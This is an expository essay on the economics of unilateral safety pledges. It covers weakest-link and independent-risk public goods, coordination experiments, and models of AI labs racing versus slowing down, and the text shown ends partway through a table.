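# What one actor's safety pledge is worth when any single actor can cause the harm

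## How one actor's safety pledge affects the total risk

A unilateral pledge is a promise of restraint that one actor makes regardless of what others do. The actor might be a laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens, a company that builds AI systems, or a state. If it keeps the promise, other people are safer too, whether or not they did anything themselves. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Some public goods can be provided even if a few actors don't do their part, but others require every actor to do so, and in those cases it is far from obvious what one actor's promise is worth.

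The textbook case is the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 story of Anarchia, an invented island, retold in *Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025). The island is circular, and each citizen owns a wedge of it from the centre to the sea. There is no government, so each citizen decides alone how high to build the dike on their stretch of coast. When a storm comes, water gets in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, including the citizen who promised the neighbours a five-metre dike and built it.

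### How separate efforts combine

Hirshleifer's point was that economists had mostly assumed a single way of turning individual efforts into a common good, namely adding them up. Write gᵢ for the effort of actor i and G for the amount of the good that everyone gets. Under the summation rule,

G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

Greenhouse gases work like this: a tonne saved is a tonne saved, whoever saves it. Anarchia's dikes follow the weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets the lowest level that any one actor provides:

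G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

And under the best-shot rule only the largest effort counts:

G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, finds a use for each formula in the defence of a city. If the strength of the city wall depends on the total labour of its builders, the efforts add up. If the wall varies in height, its lowest point decides. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters. Disease control also supplies examples. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, put the eradication of smallpox and polio under the weakest-link rule, because a vaccination campaign that left out some countries would have put the whole effort in jeopardy. (Inventing the polio vaccine was nearer to best-shot, since one good vaccine can serve the whole world.)

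A pledge has a different value under each rule. Where efforts add up, the extra effort counts in full, at least until the others react. Under the best-shot rule, one determined actor can provide all the protection. Under the weakest-link rule, a pledge by anyone but the least careful actor adds nothing. Suppose the island has dikes of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 metres. An owner who raises a five-metre dike to eight metres wastes the money. Only the owner of the two-metre dike can raise the island's protection alone, and building to eight metres raises it by just one metre, because the three-metre dike is then the lowest.

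### When each actor runs its own risk

Under the independent-risk rule, each actor has its own chance of causing the harm, and everyone is safe only if none of them does. This rule describes five laboratories better than the example of Anarchia's dikes does. One storm tests all the island's dikes together, so building one higher than the lowest adds no protection. Each laboratory has its own torn gloves and tired technicians, so preventing an accident in one makes a difference whatever happens in the other four.

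The formula takes two steps. If pᵢ is the chance that actor i causes the harm in some period, then actor i gets through the period safely with probability 1 − pᵢ. The chance that all of them get through is the product of these numbers, for which the symbol is ∏. Whatever is left over is the risk:

Total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

A pledge that takes actor i's own risk to zero lowers the total by

pᵢ × ∏(1 − pⱼ), with the product running over the other actors j

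which is the chance that actor i would have caused the harm and nobody else would have. The second factor is easy to overlook. Take a lab with a 10% risk that promises, credibly, to bring it to zero. If the four other labs run a risk of 1% each, the promise takes 9.6 percentage points off the total. If the four others run a risk of 50% each, the same promise, at the same cost to the lab that makes it, takes off 0.6 of a point, and the total goes from 94.4% to 93.8%. Care is worth most in careful company.

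How much the two rules differ depends on how much the actors' accidents share a common cause. Suppose five labs rely on the same safeguard, and only one event could defeat it, which would do so at every lab. If that event has a 10% chance of happening, the total risk is 10%, and one lab can't reduce it by replacing the safeguard. This is the weakest-link rule again, with the shared event in place of the storm. If each lab instead has an independent 10% chance of an accident, the total risk is 41.0%, and one lab can reduce it by being more careful. Real cases presumably lie somewhere in between.

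Arce M. and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, define weaker-link goods as those for which the smallest contribution has the greatest effect at the margin, while larger ones still have some. They argue that such goods are more common in world affairs than strict weakest-link goods. The independent-risk rule fits this definition. With one lab at 50% and four at 10%, a one-point cut in the reckless lab's risk lowers the total by 0.66 of a point, and a one-point cut in a careful lab's risk lowers it by 0.36. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a single family of formulas in which the product falls between the minimum and the sum. When all the individual risks are small, the product is very close to a sum. Five labs at 1% each make a total of 4.9%, and each could lower that total by nearly one point by eliminating its own risk.

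### Splitting the value of a pledge

So far we have assumed that the other actors' risks stay the same, but they seldom do. In the example of five labs that each have a 10% chance of causing the harm, suppose one lab reduces its chance to zero.

| | Pledging lab | Each of the other four | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 10% | 10% | 41.0% |
| Pledge, the others unchanged | 0% | 10% | 34.4% |
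| Pledge, its customers move to the others | 0% | 12% | 40.0% |
| Pledge, the others halve their risk | 0% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Pledge, customers move and the others then halve their risk | 0% | 6% | 21.9% |

The pledge's direct effect is to lower the total risk by 6.6 points, from 41.0% to 34.4%. In the third row, the lab's customers have moved to its rivals, and the extra work or haste has raised each rival's risk to 12%. Displacement is the part of a pledge's benefit that is lost because customers, staff, production or leadership move to less careful actors. Here it cancels 5.6 of the 6.6 points. If each rival's risk rose past about 12.3%, the pledge would increase the total risk.

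In the fourth row the rivals respond to the pledge by becoming more careful themselves, and this induced change is worth 15.8 points, more than twice the direct effect. So the sum to do is

Value of a pledge = direct effect − displacement + induced change

and in the last row, where everything happens together, it comes to about 19 points, nearly all of them from the induced change. The figures of 12% and 5% are invented, of course. But they are not extreme, and under quite ordinary assumptions the direct effect, which is the part the pledging lab controls, turns out to be the smallest of the three or close to it.

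The induced change can also be negative. In Varian's model of the summation rule, when one actor does one unit more, another that was already contributing does one unit less, so the total stays the same. *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, an early version of Caparrós and Finus's agreements paper, has a milder result for the same rule. When a group of countries does more, outsiders cut back, but by less than the group added. Under the weakest-link rule, the response is positive. If the least careful actor improves, the others have a reason to take more care too, up to the level where further care is no longer worthwhile for them.

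### Two games

Whether rivals respond to a pledge depends on why they were careless. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two standard cases.

In an assurance game each actor prefers to be careful if it expects the others to be careful, and careless otherwise. Give a lab 4 if everyone is careful, 0 if it is careful when another is not, and 3 if it is careless. With two labs the payoffs look like this, with lab A's first in each cell:

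| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A careless | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If q is the chance that all the others are careful, a lab's average payoff is 4q if it is careful and a certain 3 if it is careless. Care is therefore worthwhile only if q is at least 75%. With one rival, a lab needs 75% confidence in that rival. With four rivals who decide independently, it needs about 93% confidence in each, since 0.93 to the fourth power is roughly 0.75. With nine, it needs about 97%. The threshold for q also depends on the payoffs. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook version in which joint care brings each player a benefit of 2, minus 1 for taking care, and there 50% is enough. Whatever the payoffs, a lab needs more confidence in each rival as the number of rivals grows.

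In this game, a lab is careless only because it fears that its care will be wasted, and a believable pledge reduces that fear. Suppose each of the five labs has 90% confidence in each of the others. The chance that all four others are careful is then 65.6%, so care is worth 2.62, and every lab chooses the 3 it gets from being careless. If one lab makes a pledge that the rest fully believe, each of the remaining four sees a 72.9% chance that all the others are careful. This raises the value of care to 2.92, which is still not enough. A second such pledge raises it to 3.24, and the other three labs then do best to be careful too. Had the labs started with 92% confidence in each other, the first pledge would have been enough. (These figures may slightly understate a pledge's effect, since each lab may also expect the pledge to have reassured the others.) A pledge in an assurance game can therefore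 be worth far more than its direct effect, but a single pledge changes the behavior only of rivals who were already close to choosing care.

Caparrós and colleagues study an arrangement in which anyone can join an institution, each member proposes a level of effort, and the institution applies the lowest proposal to all members. If everyone joins, no one has to fear doing more than the rest. Each member has in effect made a conditional pledge, which is a promise of restraint that applies only if named others do the same, or only while some stated condition holds.

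The other standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor does better by being careless whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all were careful:

| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A careless | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let q again be the chance that the other lab, B, is careful. A can expect 3q from being careful and 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, from being careless. Carelessness is better for A by 1 at every value of q, so B's reassurances can't change A's best choice. If B pledges to be careful and A believes it, A learns only that carelessness will now bring 4 instead of 1.

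A penalty of more than 1 for carelessness would change A's choice by changing the payoffs, but the right form of penalty depends on how efforts combine. Varian shows that under the summation rule, a fine equal to the others' losses works if it falls on whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost. Under the weakest-link rule, he instead recommends a standard of due care, with any actor that falls short of it owing damages. The standard also helps there by giving everyone the same level to aim at.

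A conditional pledge also changes the payoffs. If B will be careful only as long as A is, A can no longer get 4 by being careless while B is careful. A must choose between 3, if both are careful, and 1, if neither is. This works only if others can verify that a pledge is being kept and B can react before A has collected the gains. A unilateral pledge gives up this influence over the other actor.

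### Which game the labs are in

The price of care decides this, and the independent-risk formula shows where the boundaries fall. Suppose the harm, if it happens, costs each of the five labs 100. A lab at 10% can bring its risk to zero at a price c. If its four rivals are all careful already, its own care removes 10 points of risk, which is worth 10 to it. If all four are careless, its care removes only 6.6 points, and is worth 6.6. Hence:

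- At a price below 6.6, a lab will be careful whatever the others do, and nobody needs a pledge.
- Between 6.6 and 10, care pays if the others are careful and does not pay if they are all careless. The labs are in an assurance game.
- Between 10 and 41, no lab gets its money back by being careful, although all five would come out ahead if all of them paid. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

Above 41, the labs would not want the precaution even as a group. The public still might, because the labs' 100 does not include the public's losses.

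Here, the labs face an assurance game over a fairly narrow range of prices of care and a prisoner's dilemma over a wide one. If one shared event tested all five labs, so that the strict weakest-link rule held, the outlook would be much better, because they would face an assurance game at every price from 0 to 10. Much of the optimism about pledges rests on the island example, which does not carry over to actors that run separate risks unless the price of care is low.

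Arce M. and Sandler give a numerical example of a similar decline in contributions. Two countries can each contribute zero, one or two units to a weaker-link good, at a cost of 2 per unit. When the benefits of extra units fall off quickly, each country nets 4 if both contribute fully, but either could net 4.5 by dropping to one unit, so full contribution is not stable. The stable outcomes are the two in which one country supplies a single unit and the other supplies nothing. In a situation like that, one country's unilateral pledge to supply the single unit gives the other the outcome it prefers, in which it supplies nothing.

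### Free riding, and actors who want different levels

Hirshleifer's best-known result is that free riding, enjoying a public good while leaving the effort to others, is less tempting under the weakest-link rule, because a citizen of Anarchia who skimps on the dike gets a flooded house. As Varian restates the result, the shortfall grows with the number of contributors under the summation rule but stays roughly constant under the weakest-link rule. Identical actors have no shortfall under the weakest-link rule, because the best level they could agree on is also one that nobody wants to leave. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reached the same ranking on theoretical grounds, with free riding least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best-shot, and reported that their experiments support it.

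But people can settle at a bad level of effort just as stably as at a good one. Cornes and Hartley prove that any common level of effort, from zero up to the lowest of the actors' preferred levels, is an equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by departing from it alone. If all the neighbours have one-metre dikes, it makes sense to build a one-metre dike. Hirshleifer expected people to reach the best of these levels, but Cornes and Hartley note that laboratory evidence has not supported him.

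A public promise might help. Varian compares a game in which two actors choose at the same time with one in which the second actor sees what the first has done before choosing. Under the weakest-link rule, moving in sequence leads to the best equilibrium, because the first actor knows that the second will match its effort. Under the summation rule, moving in sequence never raises total effort and sometimes lowers it, since the first actor may prefer to do nothing and leave the work to the second. But Varian's first actor has already exerted the effort when the second one chooses, and a promise to exert it later has the same effect only if the second actor believes it.

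All of this is easiest when the actors are equal, but they rarely are. A rich state has more to lose from an epidemic than a poor one, and more to spend, so the two prefer different levels of care. Under the weakest-link rule, overall safety cannot rise above the lowest level any actor prefers. In Varian's terms, the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets this limit, and no promise by the others can raise it. If the cost of care varies between actors, a larger group makes the problem worse, because its most reluctant member is likely to be more reluctant.

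Brooks raises a different objection, that careful actors may be able to protect themselves without their neighbours' cooperation. A nervous landowner on Anarchia can build a dike around all of his own land, including the inland side, and stay dry even if his neighbours build nothing. On the square, two-owner island that Brooks analyses, this takes three lengths of dike instead of two. That is wasteful, and the two owners would often do better to fortify the coast together, but the option limits how much harm the weakest link can do. Whether actors can protect themselves this way depends on the hazard. A country can stockpile vaccine against a known disease but may have no defence to prepare against a new one.

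### Paying the weakest

The main reply to the problem of unequal actors is that the strong can pay the weak, and would do so out of self-interest. The economist Simon Vicary made this argument in 1990, writing that such payments "involve no altruism on the part of donors" (quoted in Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007, *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*). Money that a strong actor spends on a pledge to improve its own already superior safeguards does not raise the minimum, but the same money spent on the weakest actor's safeguards may raise it for everyone.

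Lei and colleagues derive when a payment is worthwhile, using a model in which two countries differ only in wealth and each is willing to spend at most a fraction a of its wealth on the public good. The poorer country therefore sets the level of the public good. The rich country gains from a gift only if the poor country's share of their combined wealth is below a/(1 + a). In that case, it gives just enough to raise the poor country to that share.

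For example, if combined wealth is 100 and *a* is one half, the threshold is one third. If the poor country has 20, it spends 10 on its dike. The rich country, with 80, also spends 10, because anything more is wasted, and keeps 70. If the rich country first gives the poor one 13.3, the poor country has 33.3 and spends 16.7 on its dike. The rich country matches that and keeps 50. It consumes 20 less, but its dike is two thirds higher. Its welfare in the model (here the square root of consumption times dike height) rises from 26.5 to 28.9, and the poor country also gains.

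If the poor country had started with 40 instead, a gift would have left the donor worse off, so the level would have stayed at 20 even though the rich country would have preferred 30. The weakest link that is hardest to improve may therefore be one of middling wealth, too well off to be worth subsidising but still unwilling to do what the others want.

In this example, the poor country spends half of the gift on itself rather than on the dike. Building the dike for it directly does not necessarily help, because the poor country can cut its own spending on the dike in response. In the model, the two kinds of aid give the same result over a middle range of inequality, and the rich country ends up paying for both dikes in full only when inequality is very high. Aid can also lower the cost of taking care. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019)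 studies actors who know their own costs but not each other's, and finds that lowering the likely costs of even one of them benefits all. This suggests that donors can help even when they cannot tell who the weakest link is.

Caparrós and Finus extend the argument to groups that can sign an agreement and leave it at any time. Equal actors do not need such an agreement. Among unequal actors, no agreement that raises the level survives without payments, because the least interested member already had the level it preferred and loses from any increase. With payments, at least one agreement that raises the level holds. An agreement holds when the keen members gain more by staying in than the reluctant ones lose, so that the keen members can compensate them in full. This is easiest when the reluctant members are similar, none is far below the group's target level, and one member cares much more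 than the rest and can pay them all.

In the early version of their paper, Caparrós and Finus call it a paradox that agreements hold together most easily under the same patterns of inequality in which they achieve least. Members who were already close to the common level do not have far to rise. The largest gains come from bringing in a single actor far below all the others, but Caparrós and Finus find that this kind of agreement is the hardest to keep together.

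## Laboratory experiments in which the lowest effort decides the result

Hirshleifer expected the citizens of Anarchia to settle on the best dike height they could all agree on. To see what people really do, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University play a weakest-link game for up to ten rounds, without talking to each other. In each round every player chose an effort, a whole number from 1 to 7. The payoff in dollars was

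payoff = 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

and after each round the experimenters announced the lowest effort, usually without saying what anyone else had chosen. The economist Vincent Crawford sets out the payoffs and results in detail (Crawford (1991), *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). For three of the seven efforts, a player earned:

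| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

In this assurance game, nobody gains from another player's failure, and everyone does best if all choose 7. Suppose a player expects either that all the others will choose 7 or that at least one will choose 1. Choosing 7 then beats choosing 1 only if the first possibility is at least 50% likely. With one partner, the player must be at least 50% confident that the partner will choose 7. In a group of 15, the player needs about 95% confidence in each of the other 14.

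The students were not that confident. Their first choices varied widely, and within ten rounds 72% of them had dropped to effort 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort in all seven groups was 1. When everyone in a group chose 1, each student earned $0.70 per round but could have earned $1.30.

The students had understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, by changing the 0.10 in the formula to zero, 84% of the students chose 7 immediately and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of the students were at effort 1 within five rounds. Seeing nearly everyone choose 7 when effort was free did not persuade them to keep choosing it when effort cost money. A company's safety record from before the competition got expensive may reassure its rivals just as little.

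### Why the number of players matters so much

Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, attributes the decline in effort to the players' uncertainty about each other. Players' choices vary, and the lowest one decides the result. If each player independently has a 10% chance of dropping below the rest in a given round, at least one will drop in 19% of rounds with two players and 79% with fifteen. The others see the new minimum and move towards it. One player can lower the minimum alone, but raising it again requires everyone at the minimum to move up.

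Group size alone does not cause the slide. Van Huyck's team also ran a nine-player game in which the payoff depended on the group's median effort instead of the lowest. Nearly every group settled at its first-round median, and a few nervous players could not lower the others' effort.

In the weakest-link game, pairs did far better than large groups. When the same two students stayed together, 90% of the players reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend. Crawford suggests that only players in fixed pairs chose their effort partly to influence their partner's next choice. That makes sense, because no one else had a partner who would both notice their choice and play with them again.

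The economist Roberto Weber collected the results of several such experiments by group size (Weber, *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*). All used efforts from 1 to 7, and the table gives the share of groups whose lowest effort in the fifth round was the best or the worst possible:

| Players | Groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
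| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the drop in effort as groups grow has occurred by the time there are six players, and much of it by the time there are three. This matters for pledges because an industry with three serious competitors already looks quite different from one with two.

It also explains why Harrison and Hirshleifer found so little free riding under the weakest-link rule. Their players were in pairs, and in the version that confirmed the theory most strongly they moved one after the other, which in Varian's model leads to the best result. With van Huyck's payoffs, for example, someone who sees a partner choose 7 earns $1.30 by matching it and $1.20 by stopping at 6. When Harrison and Hirshleifer made both players choose at once, the players made only partial progress towards the best result.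 The two sets of experiments therefore do not conflict, because players in large groups hold back for fear of being the only one who makes the effort.

### Setting an example

When one actor goes first, the others need only slightly less confidence in each other. In a group of fifteen, if a leader visibly chooses 7, the fourteen followers must still guess what the other followers will choose. By the same arithmetic as before, each follower now needs 94.8% confidence in each of the other thirteen, down from 95.2% in each of fourteen. If a leader has a larger effect than this small change explains, it must be because the followers take the example as a cue and expect the others to take it too.

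In some experiments with weakest-link games, one player, the leader, chose first in view of the rest. A fair number of groups followed the leader to better results, but most did badly despite the leader's efforts. Leaders who had volunteered did no better than leaders whom the experimenters picked at random, which gives little reason to hope that a pledge will impress people just because it is voluntary.

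Weber started with two players, let them establish a high effort, and then added newcomers, nearly always one at a time, until there were twelve. Each payoff was 40 cents lower than in van Huyck's experiment. In nine groups, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in every earlier round, and everyone knew they had. In three others, the newcomers waited in another room and joined without knowing those results. Five more groups had twelve players from the start.

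In all five groups that started large, the lowest effort fell to 1 at some point. Of the nine groups that grew with a known history, three still had a lowest effort of 7 when they reached twelve players, and two others held at 5 and 3. A sixth reached twelve players at 4 and then collapsed, and the other three were at 1 by the time they reached full size. By the fourth round at full size, 30% of the players in these nine groups were choosing 7, compared with 5% in the groups that started large. But if each group counts as one observation, a difference this large between the two sets of lowest efforts would arise by chance slightly less than one time in ten, so the evidence is only suggestive.

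All the groups with uninformed newcomers failed, and the lowest effort in each was 1 by the time it had eight members. The founders' good record didn't help newcomers, who couldn't see it, and it wasn't enough for the founders, who still had to wonder what the newcomer would do.

In a companion experiment, Weber had a participant manage each group and decide when to add players. All four managers expanded too fast and saw effort fall. Two started again more slowly and ended with twelve players at effort levels 6 and 7. A small group of careful actors might likewise grow by admitting others gradually and showing them its record. But Weber's managers could keep others out until the group was ready, whereas existing companies and states are already taking part. Weber offers no remedy for a group that starts out large and careless.

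### Saying it beforehand

A pledge usually comes before the effort, so the other actors must decide whether to believe it. Weber notes that messages between players help small groups coordinate, but that large groups still find it hard even with them.

An experiment at the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics had more encouraging results. Players in groups of ten each had 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a common pool. If even one player contributed less than a set threshold, everyone lost €15. The players first chose their contributions without communicating. Then the experimenters reshuffled the groups, and each player sent the others a non-binding pledge and a proposed group total before choosing again.

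When everyone knew that the threshold was 15 tokens, 30% of groups met it in the round without messages and 90% in the round with messages. About three quarters of the players contributed exactly what they had pledged. The round with messages always came second, so practice might account for some of the improvement, although the players did not know the results of the first round.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 20 tokens, messages raised the average chance of meeting it only from 2% to 15%. Even when the threshold was certain to lie between 14 and 16, the chance with messages was 46%. Average contributions were almost the same as when the threshold was known exactly, but a few low contributors reduced the chance of success. With the 10-to-20 range, 5% of players contributed nothing. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten would include at least one such player, and 40%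 of the groups were in fact certain to fail because somebody had contributed less than 10.

When the experimenters also ran the game under the summation rule, with the threshold equally uncertain, messages raised the average chance of success from 37% to 50%. So uncertainty about how much care was needed was far more harmful under the weakest-link rule. Since nobody knows exactly how much care will prevent a laboratory leak or an AI accident, the 15% is probably a better guide than the 90%. Even the 90% came from ten people pledging together, and one person's pledge among nine silent players would presumably have done much less.

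People do not always keep such promises. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had earlier run a very similar experiment under the summation rule, and players facing an uncertain threshold contributed only about half of what they had pledged. The players had first played five practice rounds, which may have taught them how little the pledges meant.

### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that some promises should carry no information at all, even in an assurance game. His example, with labs in place of his players, has these payoffs (lab A's first):

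| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A careless | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose A promises to be careful. If A means it, A wants B to believe the promise and be careful too, because A then gets 9 instead of 0. If A intends to be careless, A still wants B to be careful, because A then gets 8 instead of 7. A would make the promise in either case, so B learns nothing from it and should do whatever B would have done without it.

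The objection is much weaker under the strict weakest-link rule than under the independent-risk rule. In van Huyck's game, a player who intends to choose 1 gets $0.70 whatever the others do, so has nothing to gain by persuading them to choose 7. For the independent-risk rule, take the earlier example of five labs, each with a 10% risk and 100 to lose, and suppose care costs 8. A lab that intends to stay careless faces an expected loss of 41 if the other four are also careless, but only 10 if they are all careful. It would gain 31 by persuading them to be careful, and a false promise is an easy way to try.

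A fair reply to Aumann is that A may not have decided what to do when it speaks. If the other four labs believe the promise and become careful, the fifth does best to keep it, since giving up 8 is better than an expected loss of 10. The promise is weak evidence of what the speaker already intended, but if the others believe it, the speaker has a reason to keep it. Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in 2000 and, as Weber reports, found that communication helps in small groups. Clark and colleagues tested it a year later with inconclusive results. People evidently give such promises more weight than Aumann's argument implies they should, but how much more is unclear.

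Players can avoid this problem by sending a message that costs money. In 1993 van Huyck's team made 18 students bid for nine places in the median game before each round. Crawford points out that players could learn something about each other's plans from the bids. Someone who pays $1.25 for a place in a game that pays at most $1.30 will lose money unless the group reaches the top effort, so the price reveals what the buyers expect. These groups moved to the highest effort. The result might not hold under the weakest-link rule, because there a single player can pull down the outcome for everyone, which isn't possible with a median. Still, rivals can learn more from a lab's past heavy spending on precautions that are worthwhile only if others take them too than from a press release.

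### When care means falling behind

In all these games, a careful player's worst outcome is wasted effort. A company that takes its time over safety may also lose its position to a faster rival, and Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built a game that includes this risk in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development of an imaginary AI technology. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

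The two researchers had announced in advance that they expected people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither expectation. Players chose Unsafe as readily with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%.

Across 2,888 choices by 338 people, the clearest other pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. For a player who was level in the race, had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, the estimates imply that a rival's Unsafe choice raised that chance to about 65%. Position in the race mattered too, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a one-step lead lowered the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 43%. This effect was only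 just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of a lead was a slight increase in that chance.

These results suggest both a benefit and a risk of pledging. If rivals respond to Safe with Safe, one player's restraint can spread. But a player who sticks to Safe against an Unsafe rival falls half a step further behind every round, and is two steps behind after four rounds, when the temptation to give up is presumably strongest. The experiment tested neither possibility directly, because players could not make promises. It also left out harm to the public, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks.

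Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled which strategies would spread if players copied successful ones. When payoffs strongly influenced copying, always choosing Unsafe did best at the lowest maximum risk. At a maximum risk of 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then respond to the rival's last move. At 90%, it was to start with Safe and then respond in the same way, which is close to a conditional pledge. But the version of the model that best fitted the participants' behaviour was so random that payoffs barely affected which strategies spread, so the ranking is a weak guide to what people will do.

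### From students to companies and states

Van Huyck's students could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. That was enough to hold their attention, but the stakes are far higher in delaying a product or giving up a weapon. Higher stakes need not make coordination harder, and in other experiments players coordinated more often when failing to do so cost them more. Coordination depends on how the cost of care compares with its benefit, and the experimenters chose that ratio themselves. A real company might face a ratio so much worse that it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and most of these experiments would not apply to it.

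The experiments are good evidence for the narrower claim that people who have identical interests, understand the rules and would all gain from being careful can still end up careless, simply because they are unsure of each other. There is no obvious reason executives or ministers would be immune to this, and they also have conflicts of interest.

The 100% failure rate in the table for groups of eight or more is not a forecast for eight companies or eight states. Companies and governments can negotiate for months, sign contracts, pay the reluctant and punish cheats, none of which van Huyck's students could do. Weber began his work from the observation that large organisations do coordinate outside the laboratory, and economists still disagree about how common failure is there.

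In some respects the students also faced an easier problem than actors in the real world do. They all had the same payoffs, so no player had more reason than the others to choose a low effort. A bad round cost them only a little money, and the next began a few minutes later. The experimenters also announced the true lowest effort after every round, so the students could be certain of the fact that mattered most. A state has to find out for itself whether its neighbour has really closed a weapons laboratory.

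## Models of one AI lab slowing down while its rivals race

The experiments don't show what happens when one AI company slows down while its rivals keep racing, but several economists have modelled it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies what one company achieves by slowing down.

### Three labs, one catastrophe and one prize

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each build their own AI and divide their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. A lab picks its share for capability research at the start and keeps it throughout. If that share is 50%, which Gan treats as full speed, the period lasts 18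 months.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. The danger at a lab rises with the capability of its systems and the speed at which it improves them, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A lab that slows down has more time for safety research before each new level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level with a system that might go wrong. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so slowing down makes everyone safer. If all three labs go at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan took this figure and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

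The model represents danger as a cumulative hazard H, which adds up over months and across labs. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is equivalent to the independent-risk rule. A total probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. Each of the three labs contributes a third of that hazard, so each has about a 37% chance of causing the catastrophe.

If nothing goes wrong, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π, which stands for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning without settling the matter. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075, so a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. A lab that arrives after T months and wins with probability p can expect

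payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

where r, the monthly discount rate, is 0.25%. Gan sets the prize at three times B.

### What a lab wants in return for a month's delay

Suppose that the three labs are level and one of them arrives a month later. Discounting reduces its payoff by 0.25%. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) with N labs, or about 1.7 percentage points with three. Since the prize is worth 3B, the lab loses 0.05B in expectation. Its expected stake is B plus a third of 3B, or 2B, so this is a further loss of 2.5%. The general formula for this second loss, as a fraction of the lab's stake, is κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, here one half.

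So the month costs the lab 2.75% of its payoff, and it will accept the delay only if H falls by at least 0.0275. Call V the reduction in H when all the labs delay by a month. One lab that delays alone gets only V/N. The condition is therefore

V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

and multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With Gan's numbers the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. (A value of 1% means that H falls by 0.01.)

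A common rule limits every lab at once, so all three arrive a month later. Their odds of winning don't change, and the full safety gain V counts. The delay is worthwhile if V is at least r, or 0.25%. Without such a rule, a racing lab would need 33 times as much safety to justify the same delay.

V shrinks as the labs slow down, because less danger is left to remove. Racing labs stop slowing when research gets 50% of compute, where V is 8.3%. Under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly, they keep slowing until research gets 0.06% of compute, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Research still continues at that share, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so 0.06% of a lab's compute at the end of the period is more than its entire stock at the start. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe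 would fall only to 47%.

### One lab slows down alone

All three labs start at a research share of 50%, with a risk of 75%. Gan then holds one lab at a lower share and lets the other two choose their best responses.

| One lab cuts research to | Its rivals choose | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if the same limit binds all | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
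| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

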